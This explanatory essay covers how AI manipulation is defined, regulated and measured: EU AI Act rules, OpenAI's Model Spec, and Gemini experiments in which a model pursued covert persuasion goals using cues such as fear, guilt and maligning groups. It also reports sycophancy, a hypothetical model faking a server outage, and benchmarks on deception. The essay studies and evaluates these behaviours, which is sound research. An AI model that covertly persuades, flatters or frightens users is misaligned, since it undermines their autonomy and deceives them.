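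Harm is usually the hardest element to prove. A person who injures themselves after months of talking to a chatbot may also have been ill, lonely or out of work, any of which could have contributed. The European Commission acknowledges that psychological harm is difficult to measure and may accumulate unnoticed. The phrase "reasonably likely" lets authorities act before someone is hurt, but it requires them to predict harm rather than trace its cause afterward.

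A rule about methods is easiest to enforce when it describes the method precisely. A screenshot can show that a website displayed a false countdown, but not that a technique undermined someone's autonomy.

### Critics of Article 5

Critics have found Article 5(1)(a) both too vague and too narrow. These complaints are compatible, because a company may be unsure what the rule means and still be fairly confident that it will never be penalized.

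The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the four conditions together set a high threshold and contain some highly subjective elements. For example, it says the Commission's view that subliminal techniques include those that influence how people form values and opinions may be difficult to apply. The words "materially", "appreciably" and "significant" also leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act*, a commentary on the website PYMNTS, points out that point (a) doesn't use the Act's defined terms "provider" and "deployer", so it is unclear whether anyone else can break it.

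Some of the vagueness is deliberate. The Commission insists on assessing each case individually, and a precise rule about techniques would soon be out of date. But companies need to know what to avoid, and the guidelines often refer them to other laws. Complying with data protection law, for instance, makes it more likely that a system's influence is lawful persuasion. That advice is useful, but it gives little help with a chatbot that handles its users' data properly and still flatters them into dependence.

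*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) argues that the drafters of the AI Act didn't have relationships with chatbots in mind. A companion chatbot might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed them and promise always to be there. Each message looks harmless, but over several months the child may come to rely on the companion instead of other people. Article 5 could still apply, since the Commission's guidelines mention companions that make users emotionally dependent. But an investigator would have to connect many innocent-looking messages to a distorted decision, and that decision to significant harm.

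In September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". This test is based on likely effect and requires neither intent nor a separate finding of significant harm. Roeingh points out that this test has difficulties too, because a provider would have to predict when ordinary attachment turns into dependency, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

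The proposal also contains a more definite rule about method, which would generally stop chatbots from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations. This rule is easier to check but less selective. It would stop a chatbot from bringing up yesterday's argument to draw a child back in, but without an exception it would also stop the chatbot from remembering that the child had spoken of suicide, so the proposal allows memory where it is necessary for safety.

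The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act. According to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), a leaked draft would ban ten named practices, including fake notifications and free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions. The existing consumer directive has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so authorities don't have to prove their effect on an average consumer. A new list could do the same for these ten practices, but a system that learns by trial and error may find others that aren't on it.

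## How developers define manipulation and how it is measured

A company can use a list of banned practices to keep specific tricks out of its products. A developer that wants its model to avoid manipulation in general needs a description that also covers unlisted tricks, and a way to check whether the model follows it. OpenAI publishes rules of this kind for its models. Google DeepMind researchers have written a definition and tested a model on more than 10,000 people.

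### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes several red lines that apply to every use of the models. One rules out using them for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the red lines stayed the same when OpenAI revised the document in October 2026.

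The red line doesn't define manipulation. It comes closest to a rule about purposes, because it concerns what people use the models for. A political campaign that used a model to frighten pensioners into voting would cross it. The wording fits less well if a model learns by itself to make pensioners feel guilty, as in the example of the charity's fundraising letters.

The 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values, one of which, human agency, has more to do with effects. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Read literally, this requires more than avoiding manipulation, since a reply that doesn't manipulate someone can still leave their judgement no stronger than before.

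Some of the new guidance is about method. In one of the examples that thezvi quotes, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. A good answer reports what supporters and critics think of the decision, while a bad one blames the court's conservative majority because the model remembers the user's politics. Newsroom America adds that users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one. Whether a slanted answer is acceptable can therefore depend on whether the user knows about the slant, which is close to treating manipulation as hidden influence.

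When a model expects a user to regret a decision, such as sending an angry email, the revised Spec also has it consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. This resembles Tarsney's test, which depends on what people would endorse with full information and enough time. But OpenAI doesn't want the model to act on its prediction by "substituting its own judgment" for the user's. Suppose a model kept the user from sending the email by pretending the mail server was down. If the user would have been grateful on reflection, the pretence would be deceptive but not manipulative by Tarsney's definition. It would still be wrong under the Model Spec, because the model may only help the user to reflect.

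OpenAI also had to decide which of a person's conflicting wishes counts. A user might tell the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later ask for a lava cake. thezvi reports that OpenAI wants the model to check first, and to order the cake if the user explicitly overrides the earlier instruction. He thinks people should be able to make such instructions harder to override. Definitions that rely on the target's own standards require the same choice, as with the man whose view of pastries changes between Monday and Friday.

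CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares the Model Spec with the constitution that Anthropic, another AI company, uses to guide its model Claude. In thezvi's view, the Model Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. A tester can check a single reply against a rule about slanted answers, but would need to see a model's behaviour in many situations before judging its character manipulative.

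The Model Spec is evidence of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that the models don't yet fully reflect it, so only testing can show how they actually behave.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Google DeepMind's tests build on a definition proposed by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call an AI system's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

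1. It reaches users in a form likely to convince them to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts), or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

Rationally persuasive output meets the first condition by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

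El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by its method and likely effect, without mentioning intent. They quote the definition by Susser and his co-authors, in which manipulators influence people "intentionally and covertly", but their own definition uses neither word. A notification that causes anxiety could therefore count as manipulation even if nobody had designed it to do so and the app explained openly how it worked. A guilt trip that failed could also count if it had been likely to work.

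The definition is less clear about honest mistakes. A chatbot that mistakenly warned people about their water would certainly lower the quality of their decisions, but it would be "misrepresenting information" only if misrepresentation can be accidental.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from the result of persuasion, whatever the method. For example, an AI system might give someone excellent reasons to adopt a healthier diet, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. Process harm comes from the manipulative elements of the persuasion itself, which damage the person's autonomy or ability to think even if the result is good. Tonya's friend would cause this kind of harm even though Tonya benefits from the result. On this view, manipulation always causes process harm and may also cause outcome harm, while rational persuasion can cause only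 outcome harm.

Rational persuasion in this sense has to suit its audience. Even a sound argument doesn't qualify if it uses a language or technical vocabulary the listener can't follow. El-Sayed and colleagues describe such an argument as closer to manipulation masked as rational persuasion.

Some researchers recommend that developers pay more attention to process harm, which comes from the way a model persuades, partly because companies have so far concentrated on outcomes. Outcomes also vary from person to person. An app that persuades people to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. A developer can't observe most of these results, but can examine what the model writes.

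Two of their other reasons are open to question. They see widespread agreement that the process of manipulation is harmful, but Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. They also expect process harm to lead to harmful outcomes, because people whose judgement has suffered are more likely to choose badly, but this prediction needs evidence.

In practice the two kinds of persuasion often occur together. A fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client about their body in the same session. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore also sort the mechanisms of AI persuasion by how much process harm they involve. Personalisation involves little by itself. Giving someone with a history of burnout good reasons to take a break is part of reasoning with them. But knowing that a user is prone to anxiety also makes it easier to frighten them. They consider building trust riskier,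 because an AI system that seems to care about someone gives a false impression of having feelings.

### The experiments with Gemini

Akbulut and colleagues applied the distinction to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They used the rate of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, and changes in what people believe and do as a proxy for outcome harm. Google had already published some of the results with the model's documentation and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models.

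The participants were 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. In each domain, the researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions. In the first, they told the model to pursue a covert goal using specific manipulative cues. In the second, they gave the model a covert goal without mentioning those cues, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. In the third, the control condition, participants only read information cards.

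Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, or turned over the cards, and gave their view again. Finally, they could act on that view, which in some tasks meant giving up part of their payment.

| Domain | What the model argued for | Action in principle | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | One side of a national issue, such as police use of live facial recognition | Signing a petition | Donating some or all of a bonus to a campaign group |
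| Finance | A stable fund or a risky one | Asking to see a financial adviser | Investing an extra bonus in the chosen strategy |
| Health | A stronger supplement with more risk of side effects, or a milder one | Asking to consult a health adviser | Giving up some or all of a bonus for a trial supply |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards. Causing real harm would have been unethical, so the experiments measure influence that might be harmful in other settings. Persuading someone to prefer one imaginary supplement to another is not harmful in the sense that EU law requires, and perhaps not harmful at all.

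### How often the model used manipulative cues

The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups or treating them as outsiders, making people doubt their environment, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They chose these from the mechanisms that El-Sayed and colleagues list, after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics.

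Another language model judged every reply in the public policy conversations. To assess it, the researchers compared its judgments with those of people on 499 replies from 271 conversations. Crowd-workers supplied 5,401 annotations, and experts and team members added more.

At least one of the cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when the researchers told it to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. The most common cues were fear, maligning others and guilt.

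These percentages are per reply, but people experience whole conversations. If cues occurred independently in each reply, at least one would appear in about 37% of five-reply conversations at the lower rate and about 84% at the higher rate. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures, but even the lower rate could affect a substantial share of users.

The 8.8% figure doesn't show how often Gemini would use these cues with an ordinary user. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as closer to the model's intrinsic propensity because they hadn't told the model to manipulate. But they had told it to win people over without revealing that aim, and they had no comparison group in which it simply answered questions about a policy.

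The choice of cues also affects the result. The eight cues don't include flattery, although El-Sayed and colleagues list it as a way of building trust. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 might have scored low on this test if it had mostly told users that they were right. The eight cues also omit the selective use of true facts.

Not every definition treats an appeal to fear as manipulative. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, the answer depends on whether the speaker thinks the fear exceeds the danger. A judge that counted every frightening statement would include accurate descriptions of serious risks, while one that counted only excessive fear would have to assess how serious the danger was.

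### What the conversations changed

The researchers counted a view as strengthened if the person started neutral or on the side the model or cards favoured, and then moved further in that direction. They counted it as reversed if the person started opposed and crossed the midpoint. The table shows which differences between the conditions were statistically significant.

| Domain | View strengthened | View reversed | Action in principle | Action with money |
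|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI conditions more than cards | Both AI conditions more than cards | Both AI conditions more than cards | None |
| Finance | Cue instructions most, then covert goal, then cards | Both AI conditions more than cards | None | Both AI conditions more than cards |
| Health | Covert goal less than cards | Cue instructions more than covert goal or cards | None | None |

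On public policy, the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when the researchers told it to, but its effect on people was not significantly greater. This is evidence against using the rate of cues as a simple measure of how much a model will influence people, though the experiment could have missed a small difference.

The results for finance and health are harder to interpret. Telling the model to use cues made it more effective on one measure in each domain. But the judge assessed only the policy conversations, because that was where the researchers had validated it, so the results don't show how many more cues the model used in the other two domains.

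The model had the most influence in finance and the least in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model may have helped people engage with the technical details of an investment better than cards could. If so, finance, where the model looks most dangerous, may also be where it explained the most. The efficacy scores don't separate manipulation from explanation, since they also count people persuaded by a good argument.

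Earlier research suggests that a model could score highly on a measure of belief change without using any of the eight cues. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of factual information in a model's replies did more to persuade people than personalisation or model size. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

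The cards also complicate the comparison, because they too argued mainly for one side. The researchers misdescribed them, presenting the policy cards as summaries of opinions from top Google search results and the health cards as coming from focus groups. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model did so badly against them. A baseline of balanced information might have produced larger effects in every domain.

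In the health domain, the model with only a covert goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. The researchers think its safety training on medical topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions. Participants found it more repetitive, less knowledgeable and less helpful on health than in the other domains.

Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign, pay or ask for advice, but fewer of them became firmer in their views. Influence in India would therefore appear greater under a definition based on behaviour than under one based on belief. But these comparisons pool the different conditions, so part of the difference may come from how readily people in each country sign petitions or give money in general.

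### Which cues went with a change of mind

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people were more likely to change their views or act on them when a conversation contained a particular cue. Maligning other groups and making people doubt their environment were associated with more belief change. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in both belief and behaviour.

The model may have appealed to fear and guilt because a participant was already resisting, so the results don't show that these appeals backfire. To find out what a cue does, an experimenter would have to decide at random which conversations contain it. The researchers treat the analysis as exploratory. They tested many pairs of cues and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links may be due to chance. They also revised the published results after finding an error in how they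 had filtered the data.

Even so, the results bear on El-Sayed and colleagues' expectation that harm in the process leads to harm in the outcome. If some of the cues that a developer can most easily count don't change anyone's mind, reducing the count may do little to reduce the model's influence. It could still be worth doing, because trying to make someone feel guilty for disagreeing is objectionable even if the person ignores the attempt.

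### "Deliberately" without a test of intent

Akbulut and colleagues use a definition that contains the word "deliberately", but none of their measures tests for intent. The judge reads what the model wrote, and the efficacy scores record what people did afterwards. A model that copied a frightening phrase from its training text would get the same score as one that planned to frighten somebody.

In one condition, it was the researchers who wrote the instructions who intended manipulative cues to be used. When the model was given only a covert goal, it was trying to win people over in the loose sense that its instructions told it to. That doesn't establish whether it appealed to guilt because guilt would interfere with someone's judgement.

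Researchers could adapt the test that Ward and colleagues used on GPT-4 by telling the model partway through that the participant now agrees with it, then checking whether the appeals to guilt stop. If they did, this would be some evidence that the model had been using guilt to get agreement. As in the original experiment, the added sentence might change other things, such as how the model interpreted its task.

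Without such a test, the experiments fit the 2024 definition of manipulative outputs better than the 2026 one. They measure features of the method and, separately, effects on people, so dropping the word "deliberately" would not change what they measure.

Under a definition based on hidden purposes, such as Belohrad's, every conversation in both AI conditions would be manipulative, not just those with cues, because the model concealed its goal in both. The cards might also count as manipulative, since the researchers selected them to favour one side and disguised where they came from.

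### Hidden argument and open persuasion

Ranking two chatbots by secrecy can give the opposite order from ranking them by effect. Suppose one chatbot covertly argues against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject comes up, and moves their opinion by 1 percentage point over eight weeks. Another chatbot tells its users that it will argue against their views, and moves their opinion by 20 points in a single conversation.

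If manipulation means hidden influence, the eight weeks of covert argument are manipulative and the open conversation isn't, whatever its effect. If it means any large change in belief, the open conversation is the more manipulative of the two. A company that tested only for belief change would therefore worry about the chatbot that was open about what it was doing, and might approve the covert one.

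These figures wouldn't settle the matter under Tarsney's definition either. The 20 points might mostly represent people who learned something, or people who gave in to a one-sided argument they would later reject. The single point could also include both.

El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions with an AI system could allow persuasion in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps. To measure how much secrecy contributes to persuasion, researchers would have to give an open chatbot and a covert one the same arguments for a policy and the same number of conversations. Otherwise the open chatbot might do better just because it discussed the policy from the start, while the covert one had to wait for the subject to come up. Even a small effect could matter, since a one-point shift could decide a close referendum, and the people persuaded would have no particular reason to complain.

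### Comparing AI with expert persuaders

Other studies compare a model's persuasiveness with that of people who are good at persuading. Akbulut and colleagues write that AI models can be more persuasive than political consultants and people with an incentive to persuade, citing the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues and *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why* (2026), by Schoenegger and colleagues.

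This comparison helps a campaign decide whether to replace its canvassers with a chatbot, a choice that doesn't involve information cards. It also shows that a large effect isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation. A political consultant who persuades more people than an amateur does isn't manipulative for that reason alone. A model that outperforms both might make better arguments, respond more patiently or use less scrupulous tactics, and the number of people it persuades doesn't reveal which.

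David Buss uses the word "manipulation" so broadly that a model counts as a better manipulator than a consultant if it changes people's behaviour more. Few people outside evolutionary psychology would describe it that way. But a government worried about foreign campaigns could reasonably care about the comparison even if every argument was honest, because it suggests what a campaign could achieve with a model.

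### Testing what a model writes

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests that require no human participants. *DarkBench* (2025), by Kran and colleagues, tests a model's answers for manipulative design patterns, including sycophancy, tactics for keeping users engaged, and sneaking (roughly, slipping something past the user). Akbulut and colleagues note that DarkBench covers only a single turn of conversation.

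DarkBench is a test of method, and its list of practices overlaps little with the eight cues in the Gemini experiments. DarkBench includes sycophancy, which would be relevant to the GPT-4o update, while the Gemini experiments include guilt and fear. A model could therefore appear manipulative on one test and not on the other, even if no one disagreed about the facts. Each list reflects a judgement about which practices are worth worrying about, as does the charities' list of forbidden fundraising practices.

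A single turn is also too short for some kinds of manipulation. Nagging requires a refusal followed by another request, and gaslighting usually takes several attempts. More recent benchmarks use longer exchanges. DeceptionBench (2025) examines models' written reasoning in health care, economic and social settings, and OpenDeception, by Wu and colleagues (2026), simulates conversations between AI systems. PersuSafety (2025) tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and how outside pressure affects their answers.

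Simulated users may not behave like real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues generated simulated conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative cues more often than it had with human participants, probably because the simulated users responded differently. A developer that relied only on simulations might overestimate how often its model manipulates real users. Simulations are still useful for comparing two versions of a model under identical conditions, provided the comparison also holds for real users.

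Akbulut and colleagues argue that benchmarks can't measure whether manipulation succeeds, because success requires a person who changes their mind. They are right, but this isn't a defect in a benchmark meant to detect process harm. The 2024 definition covers outputs that are likely to affect people's decision-making, and a benchmark can identify suspicious outputs long before anyone has used the model. The evidence about likely effects must come from elsewhere, however. If nobody has checked whether a pattern influences people, counting it shows only that the model uses it.

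### Matching tests to definitions

In a hypothetical example, a developer is choosing between two models. Model A uses manipulative cues in 20% of its replies, and Model B uses them in 2%. Compared with information cards, A changes the minds of 5 more people in every 100, and B changes the minds of 15 more. B would do better on a benchmark that counts cues, but A would do better in an experiment that measures belief change.

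If the developer wants to avoid pressuring or deceiving users, the cue rates are more relevant, though B may be using a trick that isn't on the list. If it wants to limit how far anybody could use the model to shift public opinion, B is the greater risk, even if all its arguments are sound. Neither result shows which model does more harm, because that depends on whether people changed their minds for the worse.

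The developer could make the experiment more informative by telling half of the participants in advance which view the model would promote. If B's advantage disappeared among those who knew, it would have depended on secrecy, which is Strudler's condition for manipulation. If the advantage remained, hidden influence would be a poor explanation, but open pressure would still be possible.

The developer could also return to the participants a few weeks later, give them accurate information from both sides and enough time to consider it, and ask for their views again. People who had accepted a good argument would mostly keep their new opinion, while people who had been misled would tend to abandon it. This would come close to the semi-ideal conditions in Tarsney's definition. The developer would still have to compare the participants with a similar group who had never talked to the model, because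 some people change their minds again for unrelated reasons. Somebody would also have to choose what information to give them, and supporters and opponents of a policy may not agree on a fair selection.
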